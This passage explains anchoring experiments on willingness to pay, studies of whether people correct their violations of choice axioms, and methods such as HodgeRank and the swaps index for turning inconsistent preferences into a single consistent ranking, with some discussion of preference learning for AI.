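In the first experiment, 55 MBA students in a market research course saw six products, which cost about $70 on average in shops, but weren't told any prices. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, so that 25 became $25. For each product, they said whether they would buy it at that price and then stated the most they would pay.

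These answers could lead to a real sale. A random device determined whether the sale would depend on the student's yes-or-no answer or on her stated maximum. If it depended on her maximum, the experimenters drew a price at random and sold her the product at that price if it was no higher than her maximum. This standard procedure gives her no reason to lie, because she may have to pay more than the product is worth to her if she overstates her maximum, and may miss a good deal if she understates it.

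The table shows the average maximum for each fifth of the class, ordered by social security digits.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $11.82 | $13.45 | $21.18 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $26.82 | $29.27 | $34.55 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $14.45 | $12.55 | $15.45 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $22.45 | $18.09 | $24.55 | $37.55 |
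| Design book | $12.82 | $16.18 | $15.82 | $19.27 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $10.64 | $12.45 | $13.27 | $20.64 |

Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as those in the lowest, and they offered more for the average wine than the lowest fifth offered for the rare one. Yet almost everyone valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one. The students seemed to know which wine they preferred but not how much either was worth to them.

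Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose she would pay between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her social security number ends in 25. Because $25 falls within both ranges, they don't determine whether she would buy either wine at that price. If she happens to say yes to the average wine, that answer sets a precedent, and she must now value the rare wine at more than $25 too. When she states her maximum prices, both will be above $25, with the rare wine higher.

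Within her range, this buyer is like the pizza agent with no view on how anchovy compares with mushroom. Her first answer settles part of what she had no view on, and her later answers are consistent with it. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered all her past choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it. Her choices would look as if they came from settled preferences, although some of them came from her memory of earlier choices. If people do become more coherent over time, as Grace suspects, they could do so in this way without learning anything about what they want.

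### Paying people to hear an unpleasant sound

Students might take a suggested price as a hint about a product's quality or its price in shops. Ariely and colleagues therefore asked people to value a high-pitched scream played over headphones. The sound had no market price, and people could sample it first.

In the second experiment, 132 people at MIT, mostly students, heard the sound for 30 seconds. The experimenters asked one group a hypothetical question, whether they would listen again for 10 cents. They asked a second group the same question with 50 cents, and a third group no such question. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, going through the three lengths three times. Each time, a computer drew a random price, and if the drawn price was above the participant's, she heard the sound and received the drawn price.

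The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40 and the third group for 44. All three groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the ratios between their prices for different lengths were about the same. The groups' prices didn't converge with practice, although each person stated nine prices and heard several of the sounds again. The higher suggested price led the 50-cent group to ask for so much that they heard fewer sounds and earned $1.53 on average, compared with $2.16 for the 10-cent group.

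The software checked each answer for consistency by asking whether the participant would accept 5 cents less and whether she would accept 5 cents more. Unless she said no to the first question and yes to the second, it pointed out the conflict and asked her to reconsider. This made each price agree with her other answers, but the differences between the groups remained.

The third experiment again used social security numbers, this time taking three digits from each of 90 MIT students, so that 678 became $6.78. The sounds were ten times as long and the payments ten times as large as before. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those above it asked for $5.76. The order of the sounds also affected the prices they asked for.

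| Length of sound | Average price when the shortest came first | Average price when the longest came first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, but the first group wanted more for 300 seconds than the second wanted for 600. Ariely and colleagues had predicted this gap. People with little idea of what a sound is worth set their first price near the suggested one, whichever sound comes first, and adjust up or down from there.

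Bidding in a market didn't remove the effect of the arbitrary number either. In the fourth experiment, 53 students bid in groups of six to eight, and the three lowest bidders heard the sound and received the fourth-lowest bid. Bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but groups that had considered $1 didn't converge with groups that had considered 10 cents. The average payment per sound was 59 cents in the $1 groups and 8 cents in the 10-cent groups. Everyone in a group had seen the same number, so the bids they could learn from were all influenced by it.

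The fifth experiment is the clearest case of path dependence. Two groups considered the same three prices for three different but similarly unpleasant sounds, one group in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents and the other in reverse. For the last sound, the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and the group that started at 90 asked for 63. The order shouldn't have mattered by then if they had treated the prices as evidence, because both groups had considered all three. The first price had more influence than the latest one, even though it came with a different sound.

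The effect also appears when no money is involved. In the last experiment, 59 people at Berkeley chose between hearing the sound and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of sound would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

### One price each

Two hypothetical buyers, Low and High, have valuations close to the averages for the lowest and highest fifths of the class, respectively. Low values the average wine at $9 and the rare wine at $12, while High values them at $28 and $38. Each values the rare wine about a third more than the average one.

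If one person had both sets of prices at once, a trader could exploit her the same way as the agent with two prices for an apple, by selling her the wine for $28 and buying it back for $9. But Low and High have one price each, so neither can lose money this way. A merchant who buys a bottle from Low for $10 and sells it to High for $27 makes a profit, and Low and High both think they got a good deal.

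Suppose a shop sells the average wine for $20. High buys it and gains $8 by her own valuation but loses $11 by Low's. Low keeps her money, which is right by her own valuation, but by High's she misses a gain of $8. This is the same disagreement as the one between u and v in the report's first table, except that it may come entirely from two digits of a social security number. Both buyers could satisfy every axiom, so we can't use the axioms to decide which buyer values the wine correctly.

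High's and Low's prices differ by more than scale. Doubling a utility function doesn't change any choice, but High buys the wine and Low doesn't. A dollar isn't an arbitrary unit, because both buyers could spend it on something else. Ariely and colleagues make the same point by comparing prices with ratings of loudness. If people rate sounds in points with no fixed meaning, it is no surprise that one person's numbers are higher than another's, but people should know what a dollar is worth in terms of other small pleasures.

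High could object to her own valuation if she learned where it came from, since she presumably doesn't think her social security number should affect what she pays for wine. But removing its influence may leave her with only the range she started with, where every price is equally defensible. She can't simply ask what she would have said without the number, because other things could still influence her answer. The group in the second experiment that got no suggested price still saw a chart of the prices the computer might draw, and the third experiment shows that even the order of the sounds can shift people's answers.

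Some of her other judgements may be more reliable. After the third experiment, the students ranked the 300-second sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that they had bought spoiled milk. Students who had considered a higher price didn't rank the sound as any more annoying. If one of them wanted $6 for the sound but only $2 for a mishap she found worse, her prices would be inconsistent with her ranking. She could fix this by raising the second price or lowering the first, but she couldn't tell from the ranking which to do.

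In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues report that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. If so, we can't always assume we know whether someone should pay for an experience or be paid for it, let alone how much.

### How well the effect has held up

Psychologists call the influence of an irrelevant number *anchoring*. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) note in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that anchoring has replicated well when people estimate facts, including in a project that repeated classic experiments in many laboratories. Studies of what people would pay have had less consistent results. Economists asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for an obviously random price, and found no effect on how much they valued the wine.

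*50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint of a meta-analysis, combines 2,603 measurements of all kinds of anchoring. It puts the average effect at d = 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.88), which means that people who see a high number give answers that are, on average, about four fifths of a standard deviation higher than those of people who see a low one. This is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.38 between the number and the answer. The correlations in the social security experiment ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, so they may look typical.

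But the published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports evidence that the effect is smaller or absent when the number is random or when people have incentives to answer carefully. The social security experiment had both features. It was also small, with 55 students, or about eleven in each fifth of the class. Ariely and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 for both wines, which at that sample size has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.55. So we shouldn't expect a random number to triple what people will pay for a keyboard, and in some settings it may make no difference.

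The problem of Low and High doesn't depend on the size of the effect. If an accident moves a buyer's price by only 5%, her preferences can still be as consistent as before, and she still can't use the axioms to decide which price to keep. A smaller effect does make the problem less important in practice, because it changes fewer purchases.

### Do people want to follow the axioms?

Neither buyer has broken a rule in a way that she could notice and correct. People who do break a rule might see this as a mistake or decide that the rule is wrong. Leonard Savage, whose theorem derives probabilities from preferences among bets, reversed one of his own preferences and described this as correcting an error. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people also see their violations as mistakes.

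The main experiment involved 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first part, participants saw general rules of choice, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries paying up to $30. They could have the experimenters apply a rule on their behalf or choose for themselves. For example, suppose a participant adopted transitivity and later chose lottery A over B and B over C. If the choice between A and C counted for payment, she would automatically get A. If she hadn't adopted transitivity, she would make that choice herself.

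There were six such axioms, including transitivity and Independence, and participants adopted each between 82% and 90% of the time. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters showed them, Nielsen and Rehbeck added an opposite for each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A, which makes their choices circular. Participants adopted these opposites only 11% of the time.

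In the second part, participants made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked many of these choices because people tend to violate the axioms in them. Adopting an axiom didn't help people follow it. People violated an axiom 30% of the time if they had adopted it and 24% of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the third part, participants saw an explanation of each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. The revised decisions could also count for payment.

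| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't switch when an unchosen option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't switch when a part shared by both lotteries changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
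| Take the lottery with better chances of beating any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that left a conflict. The percentages are shares of conflicts, not of people, and the last axiom accounts for two fifths of the conflicts. If we give each axiom equal weight, people changed their choices in 57% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 7%.

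Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. Their results for transitivity support this well, because participants weren't changing their choices to obey just any rule they were shown. When participants had adopted the opposite of transitivity, they never changed their lottery choices to fit it, and they dropped it in half of the conflicts.

The evidence for Independence is much weaker. In an online study with 500 people, more participants adopted Independence, a sensible rule, than its opposite, a deliberately unappealing one (75% against 25%). When their choices conflicted with Independence, those who had adopted it changed their choices to match the rule 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%, so participants handled conflicts with the two rules in much the same way.

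The online study also tested whether people think past a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit Independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average were about as likely to drop it (30%) as to change their choices (27%). These correlations are hard to interpret, as Nielsen and Rehbeck warn, but they don't suggest that more careful thinkers are especially keen to follow the axiom.

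The conflicts that people left unresolved are also hard to interpret. Some may reflect fatigue, since participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time an axiom came up and 40% the last time, although this difference could be due to chance. In a version that charged $1 for choosing without a rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, clearly more than chance would explain. Participants may also have approved of a rule in general but wanted to make an exception.

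### Arguing people into consistency

An older experiment seemed to show that people stand by their violations of Savage's *sure-thing principle*, a close relative of Independence. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people choices like Allais's, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and let them choose again. Few changed their minds, and violating the principle remained the most common response.

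That experiment was small and its choices were hypothetical, but *Who accepts Savage’s axiom now?* reports that, among 147 people with real incentives, arguments for the principle also didn't persuade people to follow it.

These findings conflict less with Nielsen and Rehbeck's than they seem to. In Slovic and Tversky's experiment, the advice came from the experimenters, while Nielsen and Rehbeck reminded participants of rules the participants had adopted before seeing what those rules would require. The axioms also differ. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left almost half of their conflicts with Independence unresolved, so the two studies' results aren't very far apart on the kind of axiom Slovic and Tversky tested. A replication by Varaine concentrates on comparing the axioms because they differ so much.

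*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both methods involve some education or "preaching". This makes it harder to say which answer is the person's own. She may adopt Independence when it is shown as a pattern of coloured circles without realising what she is agreeing to, or hear an argument for it after choosing and defend her choice because she has already made it. Nielsen and Rehbeck trust the final revision because people have the most information at that point. That is reasonable, but Ariely and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, since people who try to be consistent with an early answer can carry arbitrary influences on it into later answers.

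### More than one way to follow a rule

At least for transitivity, then, many people want their choices to be consistent and will revise a choice that isn't. But several different revisions would usually satisfy the axiom. Someone whose three preferences form a circle can reverse any one of them, as the pizza agent could.

In an example from Nielsen and Rehbeck, a participant picks a 40% chance of $6 over a 20% chance of $10. When a 20% chance of $7 is added to the options, she picks the $10 lottery instead. This violates the axiom about options that disappear, because removing the $7 lottery, which she didn't want, changes her choice between the other two. She can fix this by choosing the $10 lottery both times or the $6 lottery both times. Either revision counts as changing her choices to fit the axiom, so the 78% in the table may include people who made opposite corrections.

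The same is true of Allais's lotteries. Someone who takes the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second can satisfy Independence by playing safe both times or by taking the chance of $2,500 both times. These are different attitudes to risk and would lead her to different decisions about savings or insurance. Nielsen and Rehbeck don't test whether people become more or less cautious when they revise, because they chose their lotteries to produce as many violations as possible.

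Their procedure also wouldn't help Low or High, because it shows people the conflicts among their own judgements, and neither would find any in their own prices for the two wines. Even when there was a conflict, following the rule could leave a decision to make. In the online study, participants who asked for choices that fitted Independence had to pick one of the pairs of lotteries that satisfied it.

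## One utility function fitted to inconsistent comparisons

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could often remove a conflict between their choices in several ways. One proposal is that an agent in this position should adopt the consistent preferences nearest to the ones it has. This fits Grace's guess that a reformed agent will be much like it was before, and it seems to use only the agent's own preferences. But it also requires a way to measure how far apart two sets of preferences are, as the apple agent found.

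### When the differences add up

Suppose an agent can say how much it prefers one option to another. It prefers A to B by 2 and B to C by 2. If a utility function matches these numbers, the agent must prefer A to C by 4.

Differences in utility add up like differences in altitude. A hiker who climbs 200 metres from C to B and another 200 from B to A ends up 400 metres above C, whatever route she takes. If she walks in a loop, her climbs and descents cancel out. Similarly, if a utility function fits an agent's stated differences exactly, the differences around any loop of options must sum to zero, counting a difference as negative when the preference runs against the direction of the loop.

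If every loop sums to zero, we can assign 0 to any one option and find the other utilities by adding differences along any route. Otherwise, the result depends on the route, so no utility function can match all the agent's answers. For example, the agent could value A differently depending on whether it compared A with C directly or through B.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that the same rule applies to currency markets. Taking logarithms turns products of exchange rates into sums, so every currency has a consistent price exactly when no loop of exchanges makes a profit. The agent with two prices for an apple fails this test, since buying at $1 and selling at $2 doubles its money.

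If the agent has compared every pair of options, we only have to check loops of three, because longer loops can be split into loops of three. This shortcut can fail when comparisons are missing. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each by 1, and has never compared A with C or B with D. There are no loops of three to check, but the loop of four sums to 4.

### Removing the circular part

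Jiang and colleagues developed HodgeRank, a method for ranking things like films when each viewer has rated only a few. They note that the "voters" (here, the viewers) can also be the criteria a single person uses. HodgeRank finds utilities that minimize the sum of squared errors between their differences and the stated differences.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 2 and C to A by 1. These differences sum to 5 around the loop, but under any utility function they would sum to 0, so we have to remove 5 in total. Removing 5/3 from each step minimizes the sum of squared errors.

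| Comparison | Stated difference | Amount removed | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| B over C | 2 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| C over A | 1 | 5/3 | −2/3 |

The fitted utilities are 1/3 for A, 0 for B and −1/3 for C. They put A above C by 2/3, which reverses the agent's weakest preference. When the agent has compared every pair, a quicker way to get an option's utility is to add the margins of its wins, subtract the margins of its losses, and divide by the number of options. A beats B by 2 and loses to C by 1, so its utility is (2 − 1)/3.

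Jiang and colleagues also use the errors to check whether the ranking is useful. The squares of the stated differences add up to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The squares of the fitted differences add up to only 0.67, and the squares of the errors make up the other 8.33. By this measure, over 90% of what the agent said is circular. When the circular part is this large, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to consider the ranking more informative than the circle.

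The ranking in this example is fragile. If the agent preferred C to A by 2 instead of 1, all three options would get the same utility. If it preferred C to A by 3, the order would be C, B, A, the reverse of the original ranking.

Another agent prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 2 and A to C by 3. These preferences rank the options without a cycle, but their sizes are slightly inconsistent, because A should beat C by 4. The loop sums to 1, and only about 2% of what this agent said is circular. HodgeRank again gives the order A, B, C, but this time the agent's comparisons support it.

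Circularity can also affect only part of a ranking. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The fitted utilities would then be a good guide to the choice between a hot dog and caviar, but not between a hot dog and a hamburger.

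HodgeRank assigns utilities even to options the agent hasn't compared with any other. Suppose the pizza agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom by 1 and hasn't compared anchovy with either. Many sets of utilities fit this perfectly, and Jiang and colleagues pick the one with the smallest sum of squares. Pepperoni gets ½, mushroom −½ and anchovy 0. Anchovy is in the middle only because of this rule, since giving it 5 would fit the agent's only stated preference equally well.

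### Counting reversals instead

HodgeRank requires the size of each preference, but Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a method that requires only a record of what someone chose from which options. For each possible ranking, they count how many of the available options it places above the chosen one in each choice. They weight each count by how often the choice occurred and add up the results. The *swaps index* is the lowest total any ranking achieves, and they recommend the ranking that achieves it.

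If our agent faces each pair of options equally often, three rankings tie, just as three repairs did for the pizza toppings. But suppose 40% of its choices are between A and B, 40% are between B and C, and 20% are between C and A. The order A, B, C then has the lowest index, 0.2. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that ties almost never occur, because they require the frequencies to match exactly.

This breaks the tie in favour of the choices the agent faces most often, which makes sense if it will keep facing them at the same rate. But how often a choice comes up doesn't determine how much it matters, as in the example of the pizzeria that rarely has two of the toppings together.

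The index also distinguishes small lapses from large ones. If someone with an otherwise consistent ranking of ten wines once picks the second best, that counts as one swap, while picking the worst counts as nine. An older measure by Houtman and Maks treats the two lapses alike, because it counts only the share of choices we would have to discard to make the rest consistent. Echenique, Lee and Shum instead add up the money a trader could extract from a buyer's inconsistent purchases.

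These differences affect which ranking someone gets. The record of a hundred lunches below adapts one of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples.

| On offer | Chosen | Lunches |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, salad | Soup | 45 |
| Salad, curry | Salad | 45 |
| Soup, curry | Curry | 5 |
| Soup, salad, curry | Salad | 5 |

The swaps index gives the order soup, salad, curry, which conflicts with each of the last ten lunches by one swap. By contrast, Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks one option above another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. This person has never chosen soup when he could have had curry, so the rule ranks curry above soup. A third method, by Nishimura, ranks salad above soup.

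For the apple agent, a direct comparison seemed more trustworthy than a chain of comparisons that conflicted with it. The swaps index instead follows the chain from soup to salad to curry, because each link is based on 45 lunches. This is reasonable if the five curries were mistakes, but less so if the canteen rarely offers curry and soup on the same day.

### Nearest by which measure?

Two measures of nearness can give different results even when an agent's preferences don't form a circle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 6 and A to C by 1. These preferences already give the order A, B, C, so a method that counts reversals would keep that order. But the sizes are inconsistent, because the first two imply that the agent should prefer A to C by 7.

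HodgeRank removes 2 from each step of the loop. The adjusted preferences are B over A by 1, B over C by 4 and A over C by 3, which give utilities of 2/3 for A, 5/3 for B and −7/3 for C. B now ranks above A because the agent's preference for B over C was so large, even though the agent said it preferred A to B.

| Measure | Best result with the order A, B, C | Best result with the order B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
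| Preferences reversed | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of squared errors | 13.5 (with A and B level) | 12 |
| Sum of errors, ignoring signs | 6 | 6 |

Jiang and colleagues also consider the measure in the last row, which is less sensitive than squared errors to a single extreme answer. It doesn't favor either of the two orders. It also doesn't single out one repair of our original circle, because any corrections that total 5 are equally good. We could take the whole 5 from any one of the three preferences, and each option would come first under one of these repairs.

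The agent's choice between HodgeRank and counting reversals should depend partly on how much it trusts its numbers. A preference of 6 seems to deserve more weight than a preference of 1, and counting ignores this. But like the wine buyers in Ariely and colleagues' experiments, the agent may know which option it prefers without knowing by how much. Its judgement that A is better than B is then much more reliable than its 6, and it should be reluctant to give up that judgement because of the number.

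Even an agent that trusts its numbers has to choose a scale for them. The midpoint of the apple agent's two prices depended on whether we counted dollars per apple or apples per dollar. If we use logarithms, as Jiang and colleagues do for currencies, the fitted price is the square root of 2, or about $1.41, either way. This removes one ambiguity, but only for an agent that agrees to measure errors as ratios.

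In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the pseudonymous writer niplav lists what a good method for repairing inconsistent preferences should do. niplav draws preferences as arrows between options and compares two methods. One makes the fewest edits to the arrows, and the other applies HodgeRank with every preference given a size of 1.

| Requirement | Fewest edits | HodgeRank |
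|---|---|---|
| Leaves a consistent ranking alone | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a single answer | No | Yes, if ties are allowed |
| Stays fast with many options | No known way | Yes |
| Keeps a group on top if all its members beat everything outside it | Yes | In every case tested, but unproven |
| Keeps each consistent part of the preferences in at least one answer | No | No |

HodgeRank always gives a single answer partly because it can rank options as tied. For a cycle of three equally strong preferences, it makes the agent indifferent among all three options. niplav has written that replacing an agent's preferences with indifference over everything would make little sense.

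Another drawback of making the fewest edits is that it ignores how sure the agent is of each preference. Suppose an agent prefers D to C, C to both A and B, and both A and B to D. These preferences form two cycles, and both include the preference for D over C. Reversing that preference removes both cycles, while any other repair takes at least two reversals. The method will therefore always reverse the preference for D over C, even if the agent is surer of it than of any other.

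niplav also proves that the last requirement in the table comes at a high price. A ranking can keep at most two of the three preferences in a circle. If an agent has n separate circles of three options, with every option in one circle better than every option in the next, there are 3ⁿ ways to keep one preference from each circle. Any single ranking is compatible with at most 2ⁿ of them. A method that preserves each of these combinations somewhere must therefore produce at least 1.5ⁿ rankings, which is over 3,300 for twenty circles. An agent that wanted to know what to prefer would get little help from such a list.

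Neither method handles lotteries well. An agent might prefer a 75% chance of A (and otherwise B) to a 25% chance, but prefer a 30% chance to a 70% chance. The first preference suggests that A is better than B and the second that B is better than A, so we can't record both as a single number on an arrow between A and B. niplav found no satisfactory way to represent and repair all such preferences, so the survey offers no general repair for violations of Independence such as those in the Allais paradox.

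In a short summary of the work, niplav (2023) explains that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms were a convenient target, not an endorsed ideal of rationality. The distance metric also has to be chosen, because niplav's formal definition refers only to the nearest consistent preferences under "some given distance metric". If the agent has no view on whether one large error is worse than several small ones, or whether reversing a preference is worse than changing its strength, then whoever picks the metric also picks some of the agent's preferences.

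### Preferences or mistakes

One way to defend a measure is to assume that the agent has a consistent ranking but sometimes fails to act on it by mistake. The best measure is then the one that recovers that ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the swaps index does this in many models of error-prone choice. Lu and Netzer extend the index to shoppers choosing among infinitely many bundles of goods, and find that it still recovers their true preferences if a certain condition holds. Only some models of imperfect choice satisfy this condition, so we need to know what kinds of mistakes people make before relying on the result.

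Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't learn an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. They divide an agent into a *reward function*, which describes what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns what it wants into behaviour and includes all its biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour.

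Our agent's three choices could come from any of the following combinations, among others.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| A most, then B, then C | Correctly, except between C and A |
| C most, then B, then A | Wrongly, except between C and A |
| Nothing | By habit, always in the same way |
| To make exactly these choices | Correctly |
| To avoid making exactly these choices | Always wrongly |

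The fourth row is Rohin Shah's defence of the twitching agent. Most of us would rule out the last three rows as absurd and might hope to justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The absurd ones contain hardly anything else, so they are among the simplest possible. A realistic account of someone's desires and biases also has to separate the two, which takes a longer program. We can also reverse both parts of a realistic account, so that the agent wants the opposite and always aims for the opposite of what it wants. This adds very little to the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

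The simplicity argument is less rigorous than the one-line proof, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Their results hold for "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition. But someone designing a language to favour the right answer would already have to know that answer.

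They conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong, which we can't derive from observation. One such assumption is that mistakes are rare, and the swaps index relies on something like it. It is plausible for slips of attention, but it fails for the smoker who would prefer not to want to smoke. If he smokes on 95 of every 100 occasions, the swaps index ranks smoking above abstaining and counts the five occasions when he resisted as mistakes.

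The agent knows more about itself than an observer who sees only its behaviour, and it may remember that it was distracted when it chose C over A. But if all three of its preferences seem equally sincere, it can't tell by introspection which one is the error, or whether there is an error at all. *Consistencies as meta-preferences* gives an example much like the return flight to Paris, in which someone keeps paying to travel between three cities because she lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose. A method that looked for the nearest consistent ranking of the cities would reverse one of her preferences, even though none of them is a mistake.

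### Letting the agent weigh its own judgements

Armstrong proposes getting some of the missing assumptions from the agent. He wants to synthesise a single utility function from a person's incomplete and inconsistent preferences together with her *meta-preferences* (higher-order preferences). He prefers a utility function to a collection of conflicting judgements because it is easier to extend to new situations and less likely to change if the agent improves itself.

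In HodgeRank, Jiang and colleagues allow each comparison to have its own weight, so that errors in an important comparison count for more. These weights could reflect an agent's meta-preferences. Suppose our agent compared C with A after long reflection and made the other comparisons in a hurry, and wants its considered judgements to count for more. With equal weights, the order is A, B, C. Doubling the weight of the considered judgement makes all three options tie, and quadrupling it makes the order C, B, A. This last order reverses two of the agent's three preferences to keep the one it trusts most, which a method that minimises the number of reversals would never do.

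Meta-preferences can also concern consistency itself. *Consistencies as meta-preferences* discusses someone who diets, overeats and then fasts. If she wants to eat more consistently, she may still end up indulging on some occasions, holding back on others and perhaps fasting now and then. Her eating would look much the same from outside, but she would now endorse the whole pattern. The discussion of niplav's *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an early draft of the survey, includes the similar point that people should resolve their conflicts with some input from their meta-preferences, "not solely in the simplest way". It also includes the suggestion that some edits could carry a higher penalty than others, so that the penalty for removing a preference might be 1.5 times the penalty for adding one.

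The agent would still have to choose the penalties and weights. "Trust considered judgements more" could mean trusting them 1.5 times as much or four times as much, and in our example these give opposite orders. Armstrong also has to combine ordinary preferences with meta-preferences, which raises the same problem of finding a common scale as combining u and v did. And someone's meta-preferences may conflict with one another, as Aneri's would if police training changed them.

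Expected utility theory assumes a coherent agent, but Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, thinks people aren't coherent, partly because they don't know what their values are or should be. If he is right, a procedure that takes someone's present preferences and meta-preferences as data may give a precise summary of opinions she hasn't finished forming. Dai considers *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their particular judgements and general principles until they fit each other, closer to how people in his field usually think about values.

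In another discussion, a defender of reflective equilibrium claimed that in practice it always ends in a single consistent set of preferences. A sceptic asked why that should matter, since he could run the procedure, get some output and still have the inconsistent preferences he started with. The defender replied that the aim was to refine his preferences, not to change them. This fairly describes what happens when someone notices that she was distracted or misinformed, but it is harder to apply to an evenly balanced circle of preferences. The defender conceded that in theory a circle might survive all reflection. He proposed choosing reasonable starting assumptions that would prevent this, but two people with the same circle could choose different assumptions and end up with different favourites.

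Others doubt that a fitted utility function is the right goal for someone whose preferences are highly inconsistent. One commenter found acting on such a function "kind of scary" and suggested that an AI system should point out the inconsistencies and ask the person to resolve them. Another was undecided whether to look for a consistent version of someone's preferences or satisfy the circular ones as well as possible. Asking has a clear advantage over fitting, because the person may have reasons that her comparisons didn't reveal, such as a job in San Francisco. If she has no further reasons, she will have to choose without them, and she wouldn't see this if a measure of distance were used to break the circle for her.
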